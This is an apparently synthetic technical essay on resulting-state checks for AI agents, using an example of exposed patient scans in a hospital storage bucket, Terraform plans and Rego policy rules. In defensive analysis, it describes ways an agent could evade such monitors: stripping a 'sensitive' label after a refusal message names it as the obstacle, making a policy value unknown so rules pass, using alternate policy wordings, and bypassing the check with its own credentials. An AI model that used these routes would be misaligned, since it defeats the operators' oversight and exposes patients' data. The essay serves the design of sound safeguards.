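# Checking an AI agent's proposed change against rules on the resulting system state

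## Judging the action and judging the state it leads to

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Depending on its tools, it may edit files, change permissions, reconfigure servers or move money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, lists software engineering, healthcare and customer service among the settings where agents already work. Some mistakes in these settings, such as an unauthorised payment or a misconfigured deployment, are hard to reverse. Operators can have another program allow or refuse each action the agent proposes before it is carried out.

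The simplest kind of check, an action-level check, looks only at the proposal. It uses a list of permitted tools, perhaps with limits on their arguments ("refunds up to $200"), and gives the same answer whatever condition the system is in. A resulting-state check starts from the system state, which is the set of facts it can read about the system: which resources exist, how they are configured, who has permission to do what, and how the data is labelled. It works out what the state would be after the change and tests rules against that state. A rule that must hold in every state the system may enter is called an invariant.

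The difference matters when harm comes from a combination of steps. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000, where one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either payment alone fits the budget, but together they come to $105,000. The $60,000 payment order alone doesn't show that it will break the cap, because that depends on how much has already been spent, which is part of the system's state. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives similar cases, such as meetings that are each valid in isolation but overlap in time.

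### The exports/ folder

Suppose a hospital keeps its files in a storage bucket, a named container for files at a cloud provider. Staff ask an agent to prepare a place for brochures on the public website, and the agent makes an empty folder called exports/ publicly readable. Weeks later, on a different task, the agent copies patient scans into exports/ because it infers from the name that outgoing files belong there.

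Plausible action-level rules allow both steps. One rule lets the agent publish any folder on the list of website folders, and exports/ is on that list. Another lets it copy files within the hospital's own bucket but never to an outside account, and this copy stays within the bucket.

What makes the folder public is an access policy, a document that lists who may do what to which resource and under which conditions. The "who" in such a document is a principal: an identity that can make requests, such as a person, a service, an account or a role. Publishing exports/ adds an entry that opens everything under that folder to all comers, including anonymous requests, which carry no identity at all. The hospital's invariant is that no anonymous request can read an object labelled sensitive. There are four combinations to consider:

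| | exports/ is private | exports/ is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No scans in exports/ | invariant holds | invariant holds |
| Scans in exports/ | invariant holds | invariant broken |

Publishing the empty folder moves the system along the top row to a state that is still acceptable. Copying the scans into the folder then moves it down into the one bad cell. If the agent copies the scans first, publishing the folder would move the system into the same cell from the other side, so a resulting-state check blocks the publishing instead.

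In the original order, the step that exposes the scans changes no access policy, so a reviewer who looked only at edits to permissions would never have reviewed the copy. Bell and LaPadula (1973) describe the same problem in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report on military computing. In their example, a user may append to a file that somebody with a lower clearance can already read. If the user appends material of a higher classification, the reader's existing access becomes a leak, although nobody has granted any new access.

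Stricter action-level rules would prevent the exposure. The hospital could forbid the agent from publishing folders, but that would stop the website work. It could instead forbid the agent from copying scans anywhere, but that would stop every harmless copy into a private folder. Both rules cause false blocks, meaning they stop changes that would have done no harm. An action-level rule can't avoid false blocks here, because whether the copy is harmless depends on something outside the copy request.

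### Definitions, and why checking each change is enough

Here s is the present state, a is a proposed action, and T(s, a) is the state that a would produce if it took effect in s. I(s) is true when the invariant holds in s. An action-level check allows a if some test P(a) is true. A resulting-state check allows a in state s only if I(T(s, a)) is true. Since s is not an input to P, an action-level check must return the same result for the same copy request whether exports/ is private or public.

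Some rules require the state to include a record of past events. The budget rule, for example, requires the running total of payments. A rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before opening the customer's order is about the sequence of events, but it becomes a rule about the state once the state records the authentication.

Suppose the first state, s₀, satisfies I and every change goes through the check. The check passes a proposal only if the resulting state would satisfy I, and if it refuses a proposal, the state stays the same. So if the system satisfies I before a proposal, it still satisfies I afterward. By induction, every state the system enters satisfies I.

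The argument doesn't depend on who proposed a change or why. It applies to steps in any order, from one agent or fifty. An agent can't get a forbidden change through by splitting it into small pieces, because the check tests every piece and refuses the one that would complete the change. Order does affect which proposals get through. The check allows whichever of the $60,000 and $45,000 payments comes first and refuses the other, so the cap holds in either order.

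Bell and LaPadula proved an early version of this result, called the Basic Security Theorem. Their state consists of the accesses currently in force, a table of permissions, and the security levels of all users and files. A state is secure if, for each access in force, the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and the user has the required "need to know". Their rule takes less work to apply than a full test of I, because it examines only the accesses that a change adds. This is enough because the old accesses were already secure and, in the first version of the theorem, security levels never change. A revised version lets clearances rise and classifications fall, but it does not let classifications rise, because that could turn an old access into a violation without adding a new one. The copy into exports/ has more or less this effect. A check that examines only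 new permissions would miss such a violation.

For AI agents, Sterling proves the corresponding theorem about a design in which agents see only their own part of the state and can only propose changes. A central component that sees the whole state checks a fixed list of invariants, and only this component can commit a change, meaning make it take effect. The theorem covers every possible sequence of outputs from the language models and their tools, so it still applies when a proposal comes from a model's error, from instructions an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads, or from deliberate sabotage. Much of the method's appeal is that no one has to establish that the agent is competent or well-meaning for the guarantee to hold.

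A resulting-state check guarantees that certain bad states never occur, but not that the agent finishes its work. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions such as customer orders, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes. A resulting-state check should help with that problem, since it blocks every route to a forbidden state, but it would not by itself enable the agent to finish a blocked task. The result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for a replication.

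### What the guarantee rests on

The proof assumes, among other things, that T is correct. If the model of the copy command omits that copies inherit the original's label, the predicted state shows no sensitive object in exports/, and the check allows the copy. The next section covers several ways of predicting the state and their different errors.

Another assumption is that nothing bypasses the check. Bell and LaPadula's theorem does not apply unless the system guarantees that nobody can get round the rule. An agent that holds its own password to the storage service can skip the check, and so can an employee who edits the access policy by hand. Sterling's design lets a human supervisor commit changes that violate an invariant, which may be sensible, but the resulting state does not satisfy I. The proof also assumes that changes happen one at a time. If the check evaluates both payments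 against a total of zero before either goes out, both pass, and together they exceed the budget.

The first state must also satisfy I, and in a system that has grown over ten years it may well not. If one sensitive file is already public, every proposed change that leaves it public leads to a state that breaks the invariant. Applied literally, the check refuses all of these changes, including those unrelated to the file. One solution is a comparative invariant, a rule on the difference between the present state and the resulting one, such as "the change grants no access that did not exist before".

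It is also unclear how often I has to hold. Barke and Murali consider several sub-agents reorganising the same code, each in its own order, and doubt that one can name a single condition that should hold at every intermediate point. For such work, the check may have to treat a batch of edits as one change, or the rules may have to apply to the order of events.

The hardest assumption to justify is that I matches what the people who wrote it meant. McLean's 1985 paper, *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, showed that the induction doesn't help with this. A later form of Bell and LaPadula's model had a rule to stop information from flowing from higher security levels to lower ones. McLean reversed the rule, so that users could copy secret material into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The proof works for any definition of "secure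 state". He argued that the real work is deciding whether the definition captures what people mean by security, and showing that an actual system meets it.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes a machine called System Z. Whenever anyone requests access to anything, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest security level and grants the request. Each state it enters is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition because no file is classified above anyone's clearance, yet everyone can read every file.

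An agent could do the same to the hospital. It removes the label "sensitive" from the scans, perhaps because it was told in a refusal message that the label was the obstacle, and then copies them into the public folder. No object labelled sensitive is publicly readable at any point. McLean concluded that no definition of security based on states alone can be adequate and that one must also define which changes are secure. His definition allows a change to alter labels or accesses, but not both at once. This rule excludes System Z, but it would not stop an agent from removing the label in one step and copying the scans in the next. A narrower comparative invariant seems better for the hospital, namely that no change by the agent removes the label "sensitive". McLean's conclusion is also a little too strong if the state includes history. If the system records the label each file had on arrival,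 an ordinary invariant can refer to that record, and an agent cannot get around it by removing the current label.

### Conditions on the present state

A check can sometimes reach the same verdict without constructing the resulting state, by using the weakest precondition, a concept from the theory of programming. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defines the weakest precondition of a program S and a desired result R, written wp(S, R). It is the condition on the initial state that is necessary and sufficient for S to finish in a state where R is true. For an assignment "x := E", the weakest precondition is R with every x replaced by E.

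One of Dijkstra's examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, x and y, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. His invariant requires, among other things, that x and y stay positive. To find what must hold before the step "x := x − y", he substitutes x − y for x in "x is positive", which gives "x − y is positive", or x > y. So the program tests whether x > y before this step and subtracts only if it is.

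The hospital's steps work the same way. If the invariant holds now, copying the scans into exports/ preserves it exactly when exports/ is not public, and publishing exports/ preserves it exactly when the folder contains nothing sensitive. A check can test both conditions against the present state before either step runs. For two steps in a row, Dijkstra's rule is wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)), so one works backwards from the last step. Suppose the agent publishes the folder and then copies the scans into it. Copying requires a private folder, but publishing has just made it public, so the condition for the pair is "false", which no state satisfies. The reverse order gives the same result. A check that receives both steps as one plan can therefore refuse the plan before the agent starts.

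Barke and Murali illustrate such a check with an agent that tries to refund $127 on an order. The refund tool requires that the customer's return has arrived, but the record shows that the customer has not yet shipped it, so the monitor blocks the call and the agent goes back to ask about the return. This still differs from an action-level check because the verdict depends on the state of the order as well as on the request.

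A condition can be sufficient without being necessary. The rule "never copy anything into a public folder" protects the scans, but it also blocks the brochures the folder exists to hold. The weakest precondition fails only where the action could break the invariant, so it gives no false blocks with respect to that invariant. By another of Dijkstra's laws, the weakest precondition for "P and Q" is the one for P together with the one for Q, so a check can treat fifty invariants separately and get the same result.

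So when the effects of an action are known exactly, a precondition check can replace a resulting-state check. Both require the same knowledge of T, which the engineer uses either to derive the conditions in advance or to compute the resulting state when the action is proposed. Uncertainty about the effects makes the conditions stricter, because Dijkstra's definition requires a guarantee that every possible outcome of a command satisfies R. If a copy tool sometimes resets the permissions of its target folder, for example, its precondition would have to account for a reset, and the check would then refuse many copies that would have gone well.

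Judging actions also requires many preconditions, because each kind of action needs one for each invariant. Much cloud administration now uses infrastructure-as-code, in which engineers or their agents write text files describing the resources that should exist, and a tool changes the real system to match. One edit to such a file can affect dozens of resources, and it is usually easier to compute the resulting state and test the invariant on it than to derive a precondition for every possible edit.

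Testing the invariant may be hard, because access policies contain patterns, exceptions and conditions, and nobody can try every possible anonymous request. Engineers can instead use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and bit patterns can be made true. They give it a formula for "this request is anonymous, the policy allows it, and its target is labelled sensitive". If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a counterexample, a specific request that breaks the invariant. If it proves that no such values exist, the invariant holds for every request the formula covers.

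## Working out the resulting state before the change is made

Testing an invariant on the resulting state before the change is made requires a prediction of that state. The method of prediction depends mostly on the kind of change. Cloud tools can print a preview of an edit to a configuration file. An arbitrary shell command has no such preview, so the options are to run it in a copy of the system or rely on a model of what it does.

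Previews are the best developed of these methods. For now, Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026) treats configuration files as the system of record for company platforms, partly because people can review a plan before anything changes. It predicts that agents will eventually depend less on these files.

### Declared plans

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the leading infrastructure-as-code tool, with a 62% market share according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). It takes as input the configuration files and a state file, in which it records the resources it manages and their settings. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the live settings of those resources to update its record. It then compares the record with the configuration and proposes actions that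 would make the real resources match the configuration. It outputs a plan, which is a machine-readable list of the differences.

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar preview called what-if, and Amazon's CloudFormation has change sets. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the one last deployed, so it can miss edits someone has since made by hand.

Suppose the hospital's agent publishes exports/ by editing a Terraform file. The relevant entry in the plan would look roughly like this, with the access policies paraphrased:

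```json
{
  "address": "aws_s3_bucket_policy.files",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["update"],
    "before": {
      "bucket": "hospital-files",
      "policy": "staff may read and write everything"
    },
    "after": {
      "bucket": "hospital-files",
      "policy": "staff may read and write everything; anyone may read exports/*"
    },
    "after_unknown": {}
  }
}
```

The check replaces the "before" values with the "after" values in its picture of the system and tests the invariant on the result. This isn't enough to test the hospital's invariant, because the plan has no entry for the files in exports/ or for their labels. It would be enough for the rule "no folder in this bucket is public".

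### What the plan leaves out

The files are missing from the plan because Terraform doesn't manage them. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that a plan compares the declared resources only with the real objects managed from the current working directory and workspace. Staff and agents put scans into the bucket by other means, so the check needs a separate inventory of the bucket. Copying the scans doesn't produce a plan either, even though it exposes them if the folder is already public.

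Some values don't exist until the change takes effect. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* distinguishes a null value, which is absent, from an unknown one, which Terraform cannot fill in yet. Suppose the new policy also lets a new role upload brochures, and the same plan creates that role. The cloud provider assigns the role's identifier on creation. Since the identifier is part of the policy text, the whole text becomes unknown, and the entry changes to:

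```json
"after": { "bucket": "hospital-files" },
"after_unknown": { "policy": true }
```

The entry no longer includes the public grant, although the grant was never uncertain. Terraform still accepts the plan. Cloud Posse, a firm that publishes Terraform modules, explains that it would be impractical to compute every detail in advance, so users may approve a plan with unknown settings.

This makes it easy to write a rule that passes for the wrong reason. Plans also contain a simplified section, "planned_values", and HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* warns that unknown values there are "indistinguishable from absent values". If a policy is still unknown, a rule that searches this section for a public policy finds nothing and passes. The rule also has to read "after_unknown", but settings may not be listed individually there. A user on HashiCorp's forum, in *JSON plan output data missing?*,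 describes a disk whose nine settings were all unknown. The plan reduced them to a single "true" for the whole disk, so a rule that looked for the encryption setting by name would find nothing.

Defaults cause a different problem. Terraform relies on plug-ins, called providers, to communicate with each cloud. During planning, HashiCorp's current toolkit for writing providers first fills in the defaults that the provider declares, then marks as unknown any settings that the cloud will compute. The older toolkit shows such settings as unchanged, which a contributor to the forum thread *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources* calls "pretty bold". In the hospital's case, the relevant default could be a separate setting in Amazon's cloud that can block public access to a bucket whatever its policy grants. If that setting is on and no Terraform file mentions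 it, the plan appears to show a public folder, and the check blocks the change even though outsiders can't read the folder.

The plan also omits effects that a change triggers in other services. The hospital might have a rule that copies every new file in exports/ to a partner's bucket. A plan would show that rule being created, but not the copies it makes later.

Azure's what-if preview can report false changes and miss real ones. According to Microsoft's *Bicep What-If*, it may list a property as deleted because the file doesn't mention it, even though the deployed resource will keep it as a default. Such errors lead to false blocks, but omissions are more dangerous. If what-if cannot work out the identity of something in advance, it may leave every resource in a module (a reusable group of resources) out of the results. Current command-line versions print a diagnostic when this happens,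 but versions before 2.75.0 give no warning. Microsoft offers a rule that flags files likely to trigger the problem, but it is off by default.

What-if also stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and marks the remaining resources "Ignore". That label normally means a resource exists, isn't in the file and will stay as it is. So a check that treats "Ignore" as "unchanged" would approve resources that what-if hasn't evaluated.

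### Drift

Even a complete list of differences can mislead if it is based on an incorrect record of the current state. Yang and colleagues distinguish three representations of a cloud system: the configuration files, Terraform's state file, and the live settings, which can be read only one resource at a time. Drift is the difference between the recorded and live states that arises when someone changes a resource outside Terraform. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues found that engineers do this to fix outages quickly, try out performance settings, and turn on extra logging while debugging.

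Terraform's refresh detects drift in the resources it manages. If an employee closes exports/ by hand during an incident but the configuration still declares it public, the next plan will propose reopening it, and a check on the resulting state can reject that plan. A person who reads only the printed summary may get less warning because, according to HashiCorp, the summary has since version 1.2.0 included changes made outside Terraform only if they relate to something the run would modify. The machine-readable plan has a separate section for drift.

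The refresh is also optional. With "-refresh=false", Terraform ignores changes made outside Terraform, and HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. The "-target" option limits planning to chosen resources and can leave drift undetected. An agent that supplies its own plan could therefore submit one that looks clean but is based on an old record. The check is safer if it generates the plan itself, with fixed options.

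No option reveals a resource that someone created outside Terraform. Scanning the whole cloud account can find such resources, but Yang and colleagues point out that this takes constant requests across every region and resource type, may exceed the cloud's request limits and still detects changes late. Their system, NSync, instead reads the cloud's audit log, which records changes from every interface. NSync discards read-only requests, and a language model labels each remaining one as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment. NSync then removes changes that were later undone, such as the creation of a server that someone has since deleted. An agent edits the Terraform files until they reflect the remaining changes.

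To test NSync on cases with known answers, Yang and colleagues took five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources and collected realistic changes, mostly from Amazon's operating guides. A language model wrote each change into a modified configuration, which the researchers deployed to check that it worked. They then applied the modified configuration from a separate workspace, so the original workspace had no record of the change. An agent's repair counted as correct if a Terraform plan against the known answer showed no changes except bringing the new resources under management.

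With three attempts at each of 372 cases, NSync produced at least one correct repair in 97% of them, compared with 71% for an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had only general file and shell tools. With a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt figure seems closer to what an operator should expect, because an operator has no answer key to show which of three repairs is right. The model dates from early 2025, and a newer one may do better.

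Terraform plans caused part of the general-purpose agent's trouble. A plan treats the configuration as correct and lists the changes that would undo any differences from it. The agent often concluded that it should apply the old configuration, which would have reversed the changes it was supposed to record. NSync has a tool that lists only the resources that drifted and where they appear in the code. Without this tool, its three-attempt accuracy on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

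The test probably makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because the researchers introduced every change through Terraform, so a Terraform description of it always existed. NSync is also designed to keep all drift, and Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reverting it to future work. This is a serious gap for a safety check, because if somebody opened access to a folder by mistake, NSync would write the mistake into the configuration as though it were intended. A resulting-state check can avoid the problem by testing the live settings that its invariants cover, whatever the configuration declares.

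### Dry runs and copies

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can use the live server to predict the result of a change. In a server-side dry run, the client sends an ordinary request with a flag attached. The server checks the sender's permissions, fills in defaults, runs any installed plug-ins that alter or reject requests, and validates the result. It then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. The prediction therefore uses the server's current software and settings, including its defaults and local rules.

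However, a dry run predicts only the object in the request. Controllers, programs that watch the stored objects and act when one changes, do much of Kubernetes's work. A dry run stores nothing, so no controller reacts. If an agent asks for a service reachable from the internet, the dry run returns the service's description but doesn't set up the load balancer or obtain its public address. A dry run of a second step also can't build on a dry run of the first, because the first step's changes were never stored. Plug-ins that call outside programs could have real effects during a dry run, so Kubernetes refuses the dry run unless such a plug-in declares that it will have none.

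Trial execution handles both controllers and sequences. The check runs the actual command in a copy of the relevant part of the system, waits for the copy to finish reacting and reads the resulting state. This works for shell commands and programs that have no declared plan. It takes few resources for a folder of source code, since the copy is just another folder.

A faithful copy of a hospital's cloud account is much harder to make. If privacy rules forbid copying the scans, the copy needs dummy files with the same labels. Bucket names on Amazon's cloud must be unique, so the copied bucket needs a different name, and a policy that mentions the original won't apply to it. Outside services are even harder to copy, because a trial that can still send email or pay invoices has real effects, and if stand-ins replace those services, the result depends on how well they imitate the originals. NSync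 never tests its repairs by live execution, because Yang and colleagues consider that unsafe. Even to build their test cases in a controlled setting, they had to reset the infrastructure after each change and sometimes repair it by hand.

### Transition models

A transition model takes the recorded state and the proposed action and computes the next state, as an edited record, without carrying out the action. An engineer can write one by hand. For the hospital, the rule for copying might be "the target folder gains an object with the same contents and labels as the source". Such a model is fast, and it can handle a sequence of actions by applying one rule after another. It predicts the wrong state when the engineer overlooks an effect, or when the storage service changes its behaviour and nobody updates the rule.

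One can also learn a model from past runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, do this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. An expert first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. If runs left s a total of n(s) times, n(s, s′) of them to s′, and k transitions out of s are possible at all, the estimate is

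P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k).

The added 1 gives a possible but unobserved transition a small probability instead of zero. ProbGuard uses these estimates to compute the probability that a run starting in s never reaches an unsafe state. This probability is 0 if s is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the average of the same probability over the next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each one. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold.

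This formula does not include the action a. The chain combines what the agent usually does next with how the world usually responds, so it isn't T(s, a) and gives the same risk estimate for any two actions proposed in the same state. One could combine it with a transition model by predicting the state after the proposed action and then using the chain to estimate that state's risk. Because the chain's probabilities depend partly on the agent's behavior, replacing the agent's language model could invalidate them even if the kitchen stays the same.

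ProbGuard's guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. With enough recorded runs, the computed probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the monitor computes a 93% chance of staying safe, one can be 95% confident that the true chance is at least 83%. That might be a useful warning, but it is much weaker than an invariant, which must hold every time.

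"True" here means true of a Markov chain over the facts that the expert chose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover a poor choice of facts, or behaviour that depends on earlier events those facts omit. Their experiments also used too few runs to meet the bound's conditions. They used 30 recorded runs per task or scenario, but the bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks and between 185 and 1,016 for driving. The driving figures are for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored.

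The case for ProbGuard is empirical. The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the estimated safety fell below the threshold, Wang and colleagues either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
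| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but it also prevents most of the useful work. In a simulator for self-driving cars, the monitor raised false alarms on none of the safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7. At 0.3 it detected every violation in advance, though in one scenario by only a hundredth of a second. This kind of model is most useful where outcomes are partly random and no one can write down the rules. For permissions on a storage bucket, the provider documents what each setting does, and a frequency count would be a poor substitute for that documentation.

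### Wrong predictions and wrong rules

Suppose an outsider reads a scan in exports/ even though the check approved every change. Perhaps the check predicted that the folder would be private, but the folder ended up public. The invariant was right and would have blocked the change if the prediction had been correct. The error may be in T or in an outdated record of s.

It's also possible that the prediction was entirely correct. The policy might have opened the folder to anyone with an account at the cloud provider, while the hospital's invariant covers only anonymous requests. In that case, the invariant was wrong, and a better prediction would not have helped.

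An operator can measure prediction errors by saving each predicted state and comparing it with the live state after the commit. A mismatch means the prediction was wrong, even if the change did no harm. Terraform already does part of this. According to HashiCorp's documentation, it reports an error if a known value in the plan doesn't match the result. By then the change may already be in place, and Terraform doesn't compare values that the plan marked unknown. Comparing states also can't detect a wrong invariant, because the predicted and live states can still match.

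### Fixing the intended effect beforehand

An action can also break no rule and still do something the agent didn't intend. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measures this by defining the correct effect of each test action before anything runs. An action then either succeeds, fails cleanly (the agent learns that it didn't work and can try again) or fails silently (it has the wrong effect but produces no error message). Althoubi measures safety as the share of silent failures among the actions that the check admits. If the share were calculated over all actions, a check could look safe merely by refusing many of them.

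The clearest results concern edits to code. Althoubi constructed 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote each edit in several formats, and altered the files to imitate changes made after the agent had read them. When the lines had shifted by one, edits that specified line numbers, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", silently corrupted 99.1% of files and never succeeded. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never failed silently, as long as the program applying them rejected ambiguous matches.

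An edit that specifies a line number relies on the agent's record of the file, which goes out of date when lines shift. Quoting the text to be replaced works better because the edit applies only if that text is still there. Loose matching weakens this protection. It silently misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits that changed several places at once.

Althoubi's own tool applies an edit only if the match is close and clearly better than the next best one. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. Those trials include edits the tool refused, so the error rate among applied edits is somewhat higher, though still tiny. The tradeoff is that the tool completed only 51% of single edits on disturbed files, compared with 98% for loose matching.

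Althoubi tested a shell command checker on 9,930 commands, 1,986 of them valid. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. We learn less about silent failure from this test because many of the invalid commands, such as those naming a program that doesn't exist, would have produced an error message anyway. The errors in both tests were also artificial. The only real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents fail silently in practice.

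Althoubi's checks determine whether an action can be carried out as written. They would let the agent copy patient scans into a public folder if the command were well formed, so they complement a test of invariants but can't replace one.

### Refusing or allowing when a value is unknown

When the policy in the plan is unknown, the check cannot determine whether the resulting state satisfies the invariant. Terraform's own tests label this case "unknown", a status that HashiCorp says Terraform resolves only after applying the plan. The induction from the previous section requires the check to refuse, since it may admit only changes shown to be safe. But nearly every new resource has an identifier that the cloud has yet to assign, so refusing every plan with an unknown value would stop most work. A sensible check refuses only if the unknown value could affect an invariant.

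When the probability p that the unknown value breaks the invariant is fixed, refusing is better if pH > (1 − p)C, where H is the harm from a broken invariant and C is the harm from a false block. If a leak of scans is 10,000 times as harmful as a delay, the check should refuse whenever p exceeds about 1 in 10,000. But p isn't fixed when the agent can influence it. An agent that has learned that unknown policies pass can make any policy unknown by mentioning a newly created role in it. Against an agent that might do this, even by trial and error, only refusal protects the invariant.

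Althoubi's command checker admits a command if it can't find a list of the tool's valid options, while the edit tool refuses an ambiguous match. This difference seems right to the extent that a bad option usually produces an error message and a misplaced edit doesn't. Publishing patient scans should be treated like an edit, because nothing fails visibly and nobody can take back what outsiders have already downloaded.

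A refusal doesn't have to be final, because the agent can often remove the uncertainty. It can create the new role first and submit the bucket policy afterwards, when the role's identifier exists and the plan shows the policy's full text. Alternatively, the check can test the invariant for every value the unknown part could take. A role's identifier can never mean "everyone", so the unknown part of the hospital's policy cannot make the folder public, and only the known part needs testing. The check has to read that part from the configuration file, because when a setting combines fixed text with references to other resources, the plan lists only the references.

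## Writing invariants as policy code

Once the check has predicted a state, it has to test that state against the hospital's rules. Policy-as-code means writing such rules in a machine-readable language so that a program, called a policy engine, can evaluate them on every proposed configuration. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no storage bucket may be publicly readable. One common policy engine is Open Policy Agent (OPA), which uses a rule language called Rego.

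OPA has no built-in knowledge of clouds or permissions. It takes structured data, usually JSON, and computes whatever the rules define. In Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial, the user saves a plan, converts it to JSON and passes it to OPA with the name of the rule to evaluate.

A policy engine can run action-level checks as well as resulting-state checks. The tutorial's rule is action-level because it only counts changes of each kind. It gives a plan 10 points for creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) and 100 for deleting one. It approves the plan if the total is below 30 and the plan changes no access permissions.

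The tutorial's condition on permissions also has no effect on real plans. It matches only resources whose type is exactly "aws_iam", but Terraform's resource types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_role" and "aws_iam_group". A plan that only creates a new administrator role therefore scores zero and passes.

### A rule for the exports/ folder

To test the hospital's invariant, the check can give OPA a document with two parts: the plan, and an inventory of the bucket's files with their labels. Suppose the new access policy contains this statement, where the text beginning "arn:" is Amazon's full name for the folder's contents:

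```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::hospital-files/exports/*"
}
```

A first version of the rule could be:

```rego
package hospital

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_policy"
    policy := json.unmarshal(rc.change.after.policy)

    some grant in policy.Statement
    grant.Effect == "Allow"
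    grant.Principal == "*"
    grant.Action == "s3:GetObject"

    some file in input.files
    file.label == "sensitive"
    glob.match(grant.Resource, null, file.arn)

    msg := sprintf("%s exposes %s", [rc.address, file.arn])
}
```

Each "some" line makes OPA try every item in a list, and the other lines are conditions or definitions. OPA finds every combination of changed resource, policy statement and file for which all the conditions hold, and adds a message for each one to a set called "deny".

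Suppose exports/ holds a brochure and a scan, and the agent proposes to publish the folder. The plan changes one bucket policy. Terraform stores the policy as text, so "json.unmarshal" first converts it into structured data. The rule reads the "after" value because that is the state of interest, as Styra's *Policy-based Infrastructure Guardrails with Terraform and OPA* explains for a similar rule. The test on "Principal" rules out the statement for hospital staff, leaving the new public statement. The test on the label rules out the brochure, leaving the scan, whose name matches the pattern in "Resource". OPA therefore returns one message, which names the policy and the exposed scan.

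If the folder held only the brochure, the set would be empty. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that the company's hosted Terraform service passes a change when the result is an empty array.

An empty result can also mean that the policy was still unknown at planning time. In Rego, a reference to a missing value is undefined, so the condition fails without an error and the rule produces no message. The hospital needs a second rule for this case:

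```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_policy"
    rc.change.after_unknown.policy
    msg := sprintf("%s: policy text unknown", [rc.address])
}
```

Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by testing the rules. HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* recommends testing with mock input data. At least one test should use a plan that the rule should reject. A mock plan with a new administrator role would have revealed the error in the tutorial's rule.

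### Equivalent wordings and harmless matches

The first rule searches for particular text, but an access policy can grant the same permission using different text. *Grammar of the IAM JSON policy language*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, allows the principal to be a bare "*" or a map such as {"AWS": "*"}. AWS says elsewhere that the two forms behave identically. The hospital's rule detects only the bare form, so an agent that wrote the map would publish the scan without the rule reporting a violation.

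This is an easy mistake to make. In the forum question *Principals in AWS S3 resource based policy*, a user complains that one AWS page describes the map form as access for any user in any account, while another says the two forms are equivalent for anonymous users. The "Action" field can lead to a similar mistake. One of AWS's example policies grants "s3:GetObject*", which includes the permission to read files but doesn't exactly match the text in the rule.

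The engineer can add these wordings to the rule, but it will still flag some harmless policies. The same AWS example allows access to "*" only for requests from one private network. A rule that searches for the wildcard flags this policy even though outsiders can't use the grant. An anonymous request from inside the network would succeed, so this is a false block only if the hospital meant to exclude outsiders rather than all anonymous requests.

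The rule also can't skip every statement that has a condition, because some conditions don't prevent public access. AWS describes a policy that requires, among other things, a certain department tag, two-factor authentication, a secure connection and a particular internal network address. Any outsider can meet all of these requirements by setting up their own account and private network, so AWS treats the policy as public. A condition on the identity of the network or organisation can prevent public access. A condition on internet addresses can too, but AWS counts broad ranges as public.

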